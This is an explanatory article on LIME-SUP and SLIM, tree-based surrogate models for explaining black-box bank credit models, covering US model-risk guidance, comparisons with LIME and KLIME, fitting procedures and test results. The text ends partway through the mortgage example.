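# LIME-SUP and SLIM, the tree-based surrogate models of Agus Sudjianto and colleagues at Wells Fargo

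## Why a bank's model checkers wanted a new way to explain predictions

LIME-SUP and SLIM are methods for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models that are too complex to read directly. Each uses a decision tree to divide the possible inputs into regions, then describes the model's behaviour in each region with a simple formula. Linwei Hu, Jie Chen, Vijayan Nair and Agus Sudjianto developed both methods at Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks. They published LIME-SUP in 2018 and SLIM in 2020.

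The four worked in Corporate Model Risk, which Sudjianto ran. The department manages the risk that the bank's models are wrong or misused. Hu (2018), in *Interpretable Machine Learning with Applications to Banking*, described a team inside the department called Advanced Technologies for Modeling. Its members were studying methods for explaining a model within one region of the inputs, such as LIME-SUP, along with diagnostics for a model as a whole and neural networks structured simply enough to read.

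Sudjianto had retired from Wells Fargo after more than 11 years by July 2024, when the University of North Carolina at Charlotte announced his post there in *SDS Welcomes Agus Sudjianto as the new Executive in Residence* (2024). He also became a senior vice president at H2O.ai, the software company that produced KLIME, the method he and his colleagues had set out to improve on. The AI Summit New York's speaker biography, *Agus Sudjianto*, lists both positions. His preferences have also changed, and in *Model Validation Practice in Banking*, Sudjianto and Zhang (2024) favour models that need no separate explanation.

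### Model validation and the guidance behind it

Model validation is a bank's independent check that a model is soundly built, works and suits its use. When the Wells Fargo group wrote its papers, US banks organised that check around the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which the Federal Reserve numbered SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The two regulators generally wanted validators who had not built the model, would not use it and had no stake in the result, but had enough standing in the bank to get a model changed.

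Validation under SR 11-7 had three core elements. Validators evaluated a model's conceptual soundness, meaning the quality of its design and the evidence for its methods and variables. They monitored the model in use and compared its outputs with actual outcomes. The regulators also recommended varying several inputs at once, which can expose unexpected interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

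Conceptual soundness is the hard part of validating a machine learning model. A validator who receives a logistic regression, the traditional formula for predicting default, can read its coefficients and ask a lender whether they make sense. Hu noted that the newer models have no formula to read. Correlated inputs can also make it unclear which of them accounts for a prediction, which matters in credit scoring. And the models may contradict what lenders know, for instance by lowering the predicted risk where it ought to rise. Hu also thought that people tended to trust "automated" algorithms too much, and that these algorithms deserved more scrutiny than before.

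On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the three elements of validation but sets no enforceable standards. Regulators will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

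The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models, including conventional machine-learning models that score loans. The OCC confirmed this in a November 2026 framework for its bank examiners. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the April text, announced plans for a request for information on banks' use of AI.

The sentence on conceptual soundness matters most to anyone who builds explanation methods. In it, the agencies accept that examining a model's theory is not always practical, and they suggest interpretability measures or comparison with other models as alternatives. A tree-based surrogate could plausibly serve as such a measure, but the suggestion does not require any bank to fit one.

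### Black-box models and surrogate models

A bank might want to predict which mortgage borrowers will default. It trains a gradient boosting model, which adds together hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The model estimates a borrower's probability of default from their credit score, the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a percentage of the home's value), any missed payments and a few dozen other inputs. Nobody can follow hundreds of trees at once, so this is a black-box model, meaning one too complex to read directly.

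To explain the model, an analyst runs the bank's loan records through it and saves the prediction for each loan. The analyst then fits a simple formula, called a surrogate model, to these predictions rather than to the record of who defaulted.

In *Surrogate Locally-Interpretable Models with Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2020) distinguish fidelity from accuracy. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate reproduces the black-box model's predictions. Accuracy is how well either model predicts the observed outcomes. Suppose that for 1,000 similar loans the black-box model predicts a default rate of 4% and the surrogate predicts 4.1%, but 80 of the borrowers, or 8%, default. On these loans, the surrogate has excellent fidelity, but both models have poor accuracy.

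Analysts often report both fidelity and accuracy as R², the share of variation that a model reproduces, with 1 as a perfect match. A reader can't interpret an R² of 0.95 without knowing whether the analyst compared the surrogate with predictions or with outcomes. Analysts can measure fidelity the same day, but they can't measure accuracy on new loans until some of those loans default.

The validator needed a surrogate that described the black-box model, so fidelity, or how closely the surrogate's predictions match the model's, mattered most. A surrogate that predicts defaults well but has low fidelity may describe borrowers well without explaining the model.

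### LIME and the limits of explaining one case at a time

In *Locally Interpretable Models and Effects based on Supervised Partitioning (LIME-SUP)*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2018) divided validators' existing tools into global diagnostics, which cover the whole model, and local ones, which cover a small part of it. A partial dependence plot, a common global diagnostic, shows how the average prediction changes as one input varies. The average can hide opposite effects in different groups. For example, if a higher loan-to-value ratio raised the predicted risk for half the borrowers and lowered it by the same amount for the rest, the plot would be flat.

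LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, is probably the best-known local method. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published it in 2016. Suppose an applicant wants to know why the model rated her loan as risky. In the outline that Hu gave, with the distance weighting spelled out, an analyst would take these steps:

1. Simulate a large number of made-up applicants by varying the inputs.
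2. Run each of them through the black-box model and record the prediction.
3. Give each a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real applicant. The function that turns distance into weight is the kernel.
4. Fit a linear formula to the weighted predictions, with a penalty on complexity.

In symbols, let f be the black-box model, g the linear formula, zᵢ the simulated applicants and wᵢ their weights. LIME selects the g that minimises

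Σ wᵢ (f(zᵢ) − g(zᵢ))² + penalty(g)

A common choice of weight is wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ²/σ²), where dᵢ is the distance from the real applicant and σ, the kernel width, sets how far the neighbourhood reaches. Hu's example of a penalty is ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero. Other versions produce a sparse formula, in which only a few inputs have nonzero coefficients. The coefficients explain the prediction by showing which inputs raise or lower this applicant's predicted risk, and by how much.

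The explanation depends heavily on the kernel width σ, and nothing in the applicant's file determines σ. Suppose the model predicts the logarithm of the odds of default, or logit, and that this stays flat until the loan-to-value ratio reaches 80%, then rises by 0.1 for each further percentage point. The applicant's ratio is 78%. For simplicity, assume a sharp cut-off instead of the smooth kernel, so that every simulated applicant inside the neighbourhood counts equally. If their ratios are spread evenly between 77% and 79%, the fitted slope is zero and the ratio appears not to matter. If they are spread evenly between 68% and 88%, the best straight line rises by about 0.035 per point. The model and the applicant are the same in both cases, and neither explanation gives the slope of 0.1 that she would face just above 80%. Two runs with the same width can also disagree, because step 1 draws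 the simulated applicants at random.

An applicant trying to understand one refusal might accept that, but a validator has a larger problem. Hu and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that LIME needs a separate formula for every case, and that it is hard to tell from those formulas how the model's behaviour changes across the inputs. A portfolio of a million mortgages could produce a million formulas. Averaging them brings back the flat-line problem of the partial dependence plot. A validator could read a sample instead, but LIME doesn't mark where each formula stops holding. Validators need to know, for example, which borrowers, if any, get a lower predicted risk when their loan-to-value ratio rises, and the natural way to describe those borrowers is as a region of the inputs.

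### KLIME and the three complaints against it

KLIME, which Hall, Gill, Kurka and Phan of H2O.ai described in 2017, divides the loans into regions using K-means, a standard clustering procedure. K-means places K centres among the loans, assigns each loan to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its loans, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The analyst then fits one linear formula to the black-box model's predictions in each cluster. The analyst tries several values of K and keeps the one that gives the highest R² for all the formulas taken together. With eight clusters, there are eight formulas, few enough for a person to read, and together they cover every loan. KLIME is thus a surrogate for the whole model, whereas LIME explains a single prediction.

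In 2018, Hu and colleagues made three complaints about K-LIME, one of which was that its clusters are unstable. K-means can produce different clusters when it starts from different centres. An analyst can fix the starting centres to get the same clusters every time, but this only hides how arbitrary the clusters are. A tree-building procedure that searches all the candidate splits avoids this problem because it has no starting centres, though its splits might still change with a new sample of borrowers.

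They also objected that the clustering makes no use of the black-box model. KLIME does use the model's predictions to fit the formulas and to choose K, but not to place the boundaries between clusters. In the mortgage example, K-means might separate young borrowers with small loans from older ones with large loans because the data group that way. If the model's behaviour changes at a loan-to-value ratio of 80%, both clusters may include loans on either side of that ratio, and each formula will then fit a single line to a flat stretch and a slope. This seems the most serious of the three complaints, since it directly concerns fidelity. In the Wells Fargo team's own tests, regions drawn with the help of the predictions gave higher fidelity than clusters, by margins that ranged from wide to slight.

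The remaining complaint was about the shape of the regions. K-means produces a Voronoi diagram, in which each region contains all the points closer to its own centre than to any other. The border between two such regions is a flat surface, usually slanted, where a weighted sum of credit score, loan-to-value ratio, missed payments and all the other inputs reaches a cut-off. Bankers are more used to rectangular segments, such as loans above 80% of the home's value to borrowers with no missed payments. Slanted borders don't in themselves reduce fidelity, but a validator has to discuss the regions with people who run a lending business, which is hard if nobody can name the segments.

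A decision tree produces rectangular segments because each split divides the data at a single value of one input. Hu and colleagues therefore used a tree to set the segment boundaries and chose its splits using the black-box model's predictions. This is the "supervised partitioning" in the name LIME-SUP.

Both papers acknowledge that their methods combine older ideas. In 1997 Breiman and Shang fitted trees to a complex model's predictions and called them "born again trees", but each leaf (a final node, covering one region) held only a constant, so the trees grew deep and hard to read. Quinlan's M5, from 1992, put linear formulas in the leaves and needed much smaller trees, but it was fitted to observed outcomes rather than another model's predictions. Machine-learning researchers had also commonly trained a simpler model on a complex one's output, which they called model compression or model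 distillation. LIME-SUP fits a tree to a complex model's predictions, as Breiman and Shang did, and puts linear formulas in the leaves, as Quinlan did.

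## Fitting LIME-SUP and testing it against clustering

LIME-SUP has two versions. LIME-SUP-R builds its tree on the black-box model's predictions (the R stands for "response"). LIME-SUP-D builds it on their derivatives, which measure how steeply the prediction rises or falls as each input changes. Both normally have a linear formula in each leaf.

### Growing the tree on predictions

An analyst who wants to explain a default model starts with the data behind it, already divided into training, validation and test sets. Hu and colleagues reused the same three sets for the surrogate. For LIME-SUP-R, the steps are:

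1. Run the training loans through the model and record its predictions. For a yes-or-no outcome such as default, convert the probabilities to logits, since a linear formula for probabilities can stray below 0 or above 1.
2. Fit one linear formula, with no interactions, to all the predictions. This is the root of the tree.
3. Try cutting the loans in two at a single value of one input. For every possible cut, fit a new linear formula on each side and add up the squared errors. Keep the cut with the smallest total.
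4. Repeat step 3 inside each part. Stop when the tree reaches a set depth, when a part would hold too few loans, or when the linear formula already fits well.
5. Prune the tree by removing splits that do little to improve the fit on the validation loans.
6. Refit the formula in each leaf with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero.

In symbols, step 3 looks for the input j and the cut-off c that minimise

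Σ over loans with xⱼ ≤ c of (f(x) − a₁ − b₁·x)² + Σ over loans with xⱼ > c of (f(x) − a₂ − b₂·x)²

Here f(x) is the black-box model's prediction for a loan with inputs x. The analyst refits the intercepts a₁ and a₂ and the slopes b₁ and b₂ for every candidate cut.

Hu and colleagues applied LASSO last because they found penalised regressions slow when they tried them while growing the tree. They also allowed the formulas and the splits to use different inputs, so a bank could, for instance, split its loans by product type without giving product type a slope.

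### A model with two inputs

A small example shows why the search has to compare slopes. Suppose a model's prediction equals x₂ when x₁ is positive and −x₂ otherwise, with x₁ and x₂ independent and each uniform between −1 and 1.

The best single linear formula is a flat zero, with an R² of 0, because the slope of 1 on the right half cancels the slope of −1 on the left half. If the analyst cuts at x₁ = 0 and fits a formula on each side, both fit perfectly and R² is 1. Moving the cut to x₁ = c, for a positive c, lowers R² to (1 − c)/(1 + c), which is 0.82 at c = 0.1 and 0.33 at c = 0.5. A search over cut-offs will therefore converge on zero.

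Suppose the analyst uses K-means with two clusters. K-means uses only the positions of the points, which fill a square. The left and right halves make clusters as tight as the top and bottom halves do, so the starting centres determine which split it returns. If it returns the left and right halves, R² is 1 again.

With a split into top and bottom halves, R² is 0.5625. In the top half, the covariance between the prediction and x₁ is 1/4 and the variance of x₁ is 1/3, so the best slope on x₁ is 3/4. The slope on x₂ is zero. This linear fit explains a variance of 3/16 out of a total of 1/3. The bottom half has a slope of −3/4 on x₁ and the same R².

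The formulas for the top and bottom halves not only have a lower R² but also misrepresent the model. In the formulas, x₁ matters and x₂ doesn't. In the model, changing x₂ always changes the prediction, and changing x₁ does so only if it crosses zero.

An ordinary decision tree, with a constant in each leaf, also has trouble with this model. The average prediction is zero on both sides of any first cut, so no first cut reduces the error. LIME-SUP-R avoids this by fitting slopes during the search.

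### Shortening the search

With 20 inputs and 99 candidate cut-offs for each, the full search needs 3,960 regressions at the root alone. Hu and colleagues therefore first narrowed down the inputs with the M-fluctuation test, which Zeileis, Hothorn and Hornik published in 2008.

The analyst fits only one formula per node and uses it to test every input. For each input, the analyst sorts the cases by its value and checks which of them would pull each coefficient up and which would pull it down. The two kinds of case stay mixed along the list if one set of coefficients suits the whole node, but they separate if a slope changes partway along.

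Hu and colleagues found that the test sometimes missed the input that would reduce the squared error most. This can happen in the two-input model, where the standard version of the test for numerical inputs ranks x₂ marginally ahead of x₁, even though a cut on x₁ gives a perfect fit and a cut on x₂ gives 0.5625 at best. The team therefore used the test only to shortlist a few inputs, then ran the full search on those. They wrote that this hybrid "seems to work well" but gave no timings and did not compare it with a full search over every input.

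### Growing the tree on derivatives

A partial derivative is the rate at which the prediction changes as one input changes and the others stay fixed. Where a model is linear, its partial derivatives are constant and equal its coefficients. LIME-SUP-D therefore groups cases with similar derivatives to find regions where one linear formula fits well enough. In the two-input model, the derivative with respect to x₂ is −1 when x₁ < 0 and 1 when x₁ > 0, so a single cut at x₁ = 0 separates the two groups. The tree needs only a constant in each leaf, because the constants are already slopes.

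Derivatives depend on units, so the analyst has to scale them first. Suppose a model's logit rises by 0.1 for each percentage point of the loan-to-value ratio and falls by 0.01 for each point of credit score. If the standard deviations are 15 and 60 points, multiplying by them gives scaled derivatives of 1.5 and −0.6. Without the scaling, recording the loan-to-value ratio as a fraction instead of a percentage would multiply its derivative by 100 and let it dominate the tree. Hu and colleagues fitted one tree to all the scaled derivatives, treating those for different inputs as independent, and recalculated the standard deviations at every node.

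Backpropagation, the calculation also used to train a neural network, gives the network's derivatives with little extra computation. Derivatives are harder to get from gradient boosting models and random forests because their predictions change in steps, so the derivative is zero between the steps and undefined at them. An analyst could change each input slightly and measure how the prediction changes, but the result is rough. Hu and colleagues instead fitted a neural network to the boosting model's predictions and took the network's derivatives.

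This adds a second approximation, because the tree's boundaries now depend on how well the neural network copies the boosting model. A smooth network may blur the sudden changes that a validator is looking for. The team checked the network's derivatives in a simulation with a known formula and found them noisy but close to the true values. They had no such formula for the bank's data, and they omitted the details of how they fitted the network there.

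LIME-SUP-R is the better default for a validator because it directly minimises the gap between surrogate and model. Hu and colleagues generally found that it fitted better and was easier to interpret. LIME-SUP-D makes most sense when the black-box model is a neural network, or when the main question is where the slopes change. Hu and colleagues described it as much faster once the derivatives are available, and more sensitive to changes in the coefficients.

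### The simulation

For their first test, Hu and colleagues generated 50,000 cases with a yes-or-no outcome from this formula:

logit = −1 + 0.5x₁ + 1.5 max(x₂ − 1, 0) − 0.5x₃² + 0.5x₄(x₅ + x₆)

The six inputs were independent and normally distributed. The team used half the cases for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing. They trained a gradient boosting model, then fitted a LIME-SUP-R tree to its logits. The tree had three levels of splits and eight leaves.

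The tree reached an R² of 0.83, compared with 0.27 for a single linear formula. It split first on x₃, close to zero, where the effect of x₃ changes direction. Both splits at the next level were on x₄, and all four at the last level were on x₂, whose effect begins only at 1. The tree never split on x₁, which has a linear effect, and the slope on x₁ stayed near the true 0.5 in every leaf.

The interaction is harder to read. The leaf formulas contain no interaction terms, so it appears as differences in slope between leaves. The slopes on x₅ and x₆ were low in some leaves and high in others, depending on which side of the x₄ split the leaf was on. The slope on x₄ was roughly the same everywhere. It should also be close to zero, because the true slope is 0.5(x₅ + x₆), which averages to zero unless the tree splits on x₅ or x₆. Someone who read only the coefficients could conclude that x₄ hardly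 matters, although the tree splits on it twice.

The clusters did worse, with an R² of 0.679 at best. But the simulation put clustering at a disadvantage, since the inputs formed a single cloud with no natural groups. Hu and colleagues acknowledged that it was "not meaningful to apply clustering" to such data. The true formula also suited a tree, because its bends and its interaction lined up with individual inputs.

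### The tests on bank data

The personal lending data covered about 37,000 loans and credit lines, with more than 500 variables. The team trained a gradient boosting model on all the variables to predict default. For the surrogates, they kept the 20 most important variables and added four that experts recommended. They allowed the tree four levels of splits before pruning, and used LASSO for the final formulas in both the leaves and the clusters.

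For the mortgage test, Sudjianto and colleagues drew a million records at random from 200 million and used seven variables that the lending business already relied on. The tree had eight leaves. In October 2018, Hu presented another test on a million cases, also with default as the outcome. The boosting model in that test had 50 inputs, and the surrogates used 16 of them.

The table gives R² against the black-box model's predictions. The KLIME column shows the best of three variants.

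| Data | Cases | Inputs to surrogate | LIME-SUP-R | LIME-SUP-D | Best KLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 50,000 | 6 | 0.831 | 0.830 | 0.679 |
| Personal loans | about 37,000 | 24 | 0.754 | 0.727 | 0.588 |
| Mortgages | 1 million | 7 | 0.975 | 0.967 | 0.962 |
| Hu's talk | 1 million | 16 | 0.927 | 0.924 | 0.911 |

LIME-SUP-R came first every time, but its lead varied a great deal. Clustering does well enough when a model is nearly linear, because then it hardly matters where the boundaries fall. This is probably why it did well on the mortgage data. Even there, the tree's mean squared error was about a third lower (0.0429 against 0.0647), which is easy to miss when both R² values are close to 1.

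The personal loan result is the hardest to interpret. The black-box model used more than 500 variables and the surrogates used 24, so the surrogates may have lost some fidelity because of the omitted variables rather than the shape of the regions. A surrogate with all the variables would have separated the two causes, but Hu and colleagues didn't report one.

They also reported AUC, the chance that a model scores a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. The methods were much closer on this measure of accuracy. On personal loans, LIME-SUP-R reached 0.740 and the best KLIME variant 0.723. On mortgages, the figures were 0.834 and 0.832. The comparison tables omit the boosting models' own AUCs, so a reader can't tell how much less accurate the surrogates were.

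A low overall error can also hide large errors in some regions, so the team compared errors region by region, first within the tree's leaves and then within the clusters. LIME-SUP-R had lower error than KLIME even within the clusters, which Hu and colleagues called "rather startling" when they first saw it in the simulation. LIME-SUP-D was less reliable, doing worse than KLIME in some regions of the mortgage data and in two of the eight clusters in Hu's later test. The 2018 paper left the differences between the two versions for further research.

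A tree can fit less well within individual leaves than it does overall. In the mortgage tree, R² within the leaves ranged from 0.88 to 0.97, compared with 0.975 overall. The overall R² includes how well the tree separates high-risk leaves from low-risk ones, while a leaf's R² covers only the variation inside that leaf. Someone relying on one leaf's formula therefore needs the R² for that leaf.

The most useful finding for a lender came from Hu's later test and concerned an input called "horizon", presumably how far ahead the model was predicting. Its coefficient was positive for borrowers who were up to date with their payments and negative for those who were behind. The overall effect across all borrowers was close to zero, so a partial dependence plot would have been almost flat. The tree also showed that the loan-to-value ratio mattered most in its middle range, and that credit score had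 less effect when the ratio was high.

### What the comparison with KLIME can support

Hu and colleagues wrote their own version of KLIME. They standardised the inputs, set the number of clusters equal to the number of leaves, and tried three clustering methods. The first used ordinary distance, the second adjusted distance for correlations between inputs, and the third used principal components, which are combinations of inputs that capture most of their variation.

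Fixing the number of clusters was reasonable for this comparison because it gave each method the same number of formulas, so the difference in R² came from where the boundaries fell. But H2O.ai's product chooses the number of clusters by R², so it might have scored better than the team's version, though possibly with many more formulas to read.

H2O.ai also changed its method soon afterwards. According to the *H2O Driverless AI Release Notes*, KLIME began clustering on only a subset of the inputs in September 2018. A later manual page, *MLI for Regular (Non-Time-Series) Experiments*, explains that the software ranks the inputs by importance in a random forest surrogate and by default uses no more than the top quarter, unless there are six or fewer inputs. This partly answers the complaint that clustering ignores the black-box model, because the model's predictions now influence which inputs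 are used for clustering. The change could matter most when there are many inputs, as in the personal loan test, because unimportant ones can dominate the distances between loans. The tests in the June 2018 paper predate this version, and Hu's October test used only the team's own three variants.

Hu and colleagues left LIME out of all their tests because they wanted formulas that covered the whole input space. Their results therefore support supervised regions over clusters, but Hu and colleagues offer only arguments against LIME. They could have compared LIME-SUP with LIME directly by taking a few thousand test loans, changing the inputs slightly, and measuring which method's formula better predicted the model's response.

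Hu and colleagues did not test stability either. They had called KLIME's clusters unstable and wrote that trees were more stable "in our experience", but they reported no repeated runs of either method and no trees grown on different samples of borrowers. The lending data are proprietary, so nobody outside the bank can run these tests on the same records.

### LIME-SUP in H2O's software

H2O.ai added an early "alpha" version of LIME-SUP to its Driverless AI program on June 26, 2018, less than four weeks after the date on the Wells Fargo paper. The program automatically builds predictive models and explains them. Users could choose LIME-SUP in place of KLIME, which remained the default. According to the later manual, the tree could have two to five levels, with three as the default.

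H2O.ai's LIME-SUP is looser than the method Hu and colleagues tested. It takes its regions from the leaves of Driverless AI's surrogate decision tree and only then fits a linear formula in each. The manual for version 1.10, *Understanding the Model Interpretation Page*, describes that tree's leaves by their predicted probabilities, so it appears to be an ordinary tree with one value per leaf. Nothing in the way such a tree is fitted favors the right first cut in the two-input model. Driverless AI users therefore can't judge from the Wells Fargo scores how well the product's version will work.

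Version 1.10 still offered LIME-SUP, but users had to turn on the explainer it shared with KLIME. H2O.ai ended support for that version in August 2025, and its page of *Driverless AI prior releases* lists 2.5.2, from October 30, 2026, as the latest. The current product page, *H2O Driverless AI*, advertises KLIME and surrogate decision trees but doesn't mention LIME-SUP. The *Change Log* entries from April 2023 to November 2024 record no removal, so it is unclear whether the current version still includes LIME-SUP.

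## Fitting and reading a SLIM tree

SLIM (Surrogate Locally-Interpretable Models) is a 2020 revision of LIME-SUP-R. It still grows one tree on the black-box model's predictions and evaluates each split by fitting a formula on each side. Unlike LIME-SUP-R, it allows curves in the leaves, searches for splits faster and adds two measures for reading the finished tree. *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems* (Ustun and Rudin, 2015) uses the same acronym for an unrelated method that builds scoring systems with small whole-number weights.

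### Curved effects inside the leaves

LIME-SUP fits a linear formula in each leaf, so its tree has to split wherever an effect bends. In the 2018 simulation, five of the tree's seven splits handled bends in the effects of x₂ and x₃, and only the two splits on x₄ handled an interaction. A reader who didn't know the true formula would have had trouble telling the two kinds of split apart.

Hu and colleagues let each SLIM leaf hold any main-effects model, meaning one that adds up a separate effect for each input:

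h(x) = b₀ + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + hₚ(xₚ)

Each hⱼ can be a straight line, a spline or a smooth curve from a generalized additive model. The team expected to need curves in practice and used B-splines in all their tests. The simplest kind, a linear B-spline, is a chain of straight segments that meet at fixed values called knots. The team placed the knots at quantiles, so each segment covers roughly the same number of cases.

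Suppose again that the predicted log-odds of default stay flat up to a loan-to-value ratio of 80% and then rise. LIME-SUP needs a split near 80% to reproduce this, but SLIM can do it inside one leaf, using a spline with a knot there. If the splines follow every curve well, any remaining error must come from interactions, so the splits show where the effect of one input depends on another. With too few knots, the tree may still split just to follow a curve.

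Splines can give a leaf formula up to about 380 terms when there are 19 inputs and 20 knots per input. That is too many to read one by one, so the analyst plots each hⱼ and reads the leaf as a set of curves, one per input. Hu and colleagues used ridge regression while growing the tree because it is fast and handles correlated inputs well, and they made LASSO an optional last step.

### A faster search

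With 100 inputs and 50 cut-offs for each, choosing the root split alone means comparing 5,000 cuts and fitting 10,000 formulas. The team searched every input and reduced the computation needed for each fit, instead of shortening the list of inputs with the M-fluctuation test as it had in 2018.

Their shortcut works because a least-squares regression needs only certain totals, not the individual loans. With one input x and a prediction y, the totals are the number of loans and the sums of x, y, x², xy and y². An analyst who has these totals for two groups of loans can add them together and get the regression for the combined group. To test cuts on the loan-to-value ratio, the analyst would take these steps:

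1. Sort the loans into K bins by their loan-to-value ratio.
2. Compute the totals once for each bin. For a formula with p terms, they consist of a p × p table of sums of products, the Gram matrix XᵀX, along with XᵀY and YᵀY.
3. For each candidate cut, add up the totals of the bins on the left, and do the same on the right.
4. Solve for the coefficients and the squared error on each side.

On either side of the cut, the solution is

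β = (XᵀX)⁻¹ XᵀY

squared error = YᵀY − 2βᵀXᵀY + βᵀXᵀXβ

Without the shortcut, the analyst has to go through all n loans again for every cut, so testing K cuts on one input takes O(K(np² + p³)) operations. The np² term is for building the Gram matrices, and the p³ term is for solving for the coefficients. With the shortcut, the analyst builds the matrices only once, which reduces the total to O(np² + Kp³). For a million loans, 20 terms and 50 bins, that is about 400 million operations instead of 20 billion.

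The saving is smaller in small nodes with long formulas. With 10,000 loans and 380 terms, solving for the coefficients takes more work than building the matrices, and the saving is only about 18-fold. Hu and colleagues reported no running times. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) still lists a long running time among SLIM's possible drawbacks.

The binning idea came from gradient boosting programs such as XGBoost, whose small trees have a constant in each leaf. Shi, Li and Li (2018), in *Gradient Boosting with Piece-Wise Linear Regression Trees*, had already extended it to boosted trees with linear formulas in the leaves. They found that using every input in every formula took too much computation. In one test, they cut the training time almost 15-fold by limiting each leaf's formula to inputs that the tree had split on above that leaf. SLIM can use longer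 formulas because it grows one tree instead of hundreds.

Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, warned that an exhaustive search may favor inputs with more possible cuts. An input with 50 possible cuts has more chances to reduce the error by luck than an input with one. Hu and colleagues wrote their program in Python, but Herbinger and colleagues could not find a public version and wrote their own in R. The R version stops splitting when the improvement becomes too small, whereas the original grows a larger tree and prunes it.

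### Two measures for reading the tree

The first measure is the importance of an input within a leaf. For input j in leaf k, it is the variance of the fitted effect over the cases in that leaf:

vⱼₖ = Var(hⱼₖ(xⱼ))

An input's importance in a leaf is low if its curve is nearly flat or if the input hardly varies there. An input can therefore decide the first split and still have no importance in any leaf. Hu and colleagues preferred this measure to permutation importance, which takes more computation. To calculate permutation importance, the analyst shuffles one input's values among the cases and checks how much worse the predictions become.

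The other measure shows which effects changed at a split. Suppose a parent node P splits into two child nodes, and case i goes to child C. For each input j, the analyst computes the change in that input's contribution to the prediction:

dᵢⱼ = hⱼP(xᵢⱼ) − hⱼC(xᵢⱼ)

The input's share in the split is the variance of this change over all cases in the parent, divided by the total over all inputs:

pⱼ = Var(dᵢⱼ) / Σₘ Var(dᵢₘ)

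In the two-input model from the LIME-SUP discussion, a split on x₁ at zero changes only the effect of x₂, so x₂'s share is 100%. Together, the split and the share show that x₁ and x₂ interact.

Shares add up to 100% at every split, even when the split barely improves the fit. A reader therefore also needs the drop in squared error, which Hu and colleagues show at each node.

### Simulations and bike rentals

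Hu and colleagues first tested SLIM on a formula with no interactions, where the right tree has no splits. They generated 100,000 cases with ten inputs, two of which had no effect, and added random noise with a variance of 0.25. They trained an XGBoost model on about two-thirds of the cases and fitted SLIM to its predictions. The pruning rule removed splits where the fit was already nearly perfect or where the drop in error was less than 2% of the drop at the root. Only the root remained, with a fidelity R² of 0.998 on the test cases.

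For the second simulation, they added four interaction terms:

2·[x₁ > 0]·[x₂ > 0]·x₃ + 2·[x₁ > 0]·x₄ + 4·max(x₅, 0)^|x₆| + |x₇ + x₈|

Each square bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not. The tree first split on x₁ near zero, with a share of 80% for x₄ and 19% for x₃. The formula implies almost exactly these shares. Before the split, the interaction terms give x₄ an average slope of 1. After it, they give x₄ a slope of 0 on the left and 2 on the right, a change of 1 on each side. For x₃, the slope goes from 0.5 to 0 or 1, a change of 0.5. Variance grows with the square of the change, and the inputs have equal spread, so the ratio of x₄'s share to x₃'s is 4 to 1.

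The last term was harder to fit. It has a crease along the diagonal where x₇ and x₈ cancel out, and a tree that splits on one input at a time can only approximate a diagonal in steps. The full tree therefore split on these two inputs repeatedly and had 32 leaves. Hu and colleagues considered that too many to interpret and pruned it to 12.

The table gives test results for both simulations and for a bike-rental dataset. The errors are mean squared errors against the actual outcomes.

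| Data | Leaves | Fidelity R² | SLIM's error | XGBoost's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interactions | 1 | 0.998 | 0.251 | 0.265 |
| Interactions, full tree | 32 | 0.992 | 0.289 | 0.294 |
| Interactions, pruned tree | 12 | 0.985 | 0.355 | 0.294 |
| Bike rentals | 3 | 0.986 | 0.186 | 0.157 |

In the simulations, even a perfect model would have an error of about 0.25 because of the noise. Pruning raised the avoidable part of SLIM's error, the amount above 0.25, from about 0.04 to 0.105, but it lowered the fidelity R² by only 0.007. An analyst who chooses the size of a tree by R² alone could easily miss the increase.

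In the first simulation, SLIM predicted outcomes slightly better than XGBoost, the model it was explaining. XGBoost's training error was 0.239, below the noise level, so it had learned some of the noise. SLIM smoothed part of that noise away, which improved its predictions, but a validator who studied only SLIM could miss XGBoost's overfitting.

Fidelity can also be lower than in these tests. In *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees*, Zhou, Chen and Hu (2022) used SLIM trees to calculate Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs. For numerical outcomes without interactions, their trees had a test R² above 0.99. With interactions, R² ranged from 0.892 to 0.986 and was lowest when the inputs were uncorrelated.

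The bike-rental data cover about 17,000 hours of the Capital Bikeshare system in 2011 and 2012. XGBoost predicted the logarithm of the number of rentals from 11 inputs. The working-day indicator was one of the three most important inputs, but its partial dependence plot was almost flat. The SLIM tree's first split separated working days from other days, and the hour's share in that split was more than 98%. Rentals peaked at commuting times on working days and between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m. on other days. These differences largely cancelled out in the average, which explains the flat plot. The tree then split working days by temperature and stopped at three leaves. It was easy to read, but its error was 18% higher than XGBoost's.

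### The mortgage tree

The main example in the 2020 paper uses one million accounts from a portfolio of home loans, altered for confidentiality. Hu and colleagues trained XGBoost to predict default from 50 inputs. For SLIM they took the 20 most important inputs and removed one that nearly duplicated another. The remaining 19 included the borrower's FICO score (a widely used US credit score), the loan-to-value ratio, the unemployment rate and the prediction horizon. Each input had a spline with 20 knots, and the tree could grow five levels deep before pruning.

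The tree split first on delinquency, which separates borrowers who are behind on their payments from those who are current. FICO had a share of 48% in this split, the loan-to-value ratio 24% and the horizon 13%, so these three inputs affect predicted risk differently once a borrower has fallen behind. Delinquency is a yes-or-no input with only one possible cut, so the search can't have chosen it merely because it had more cuts to try.

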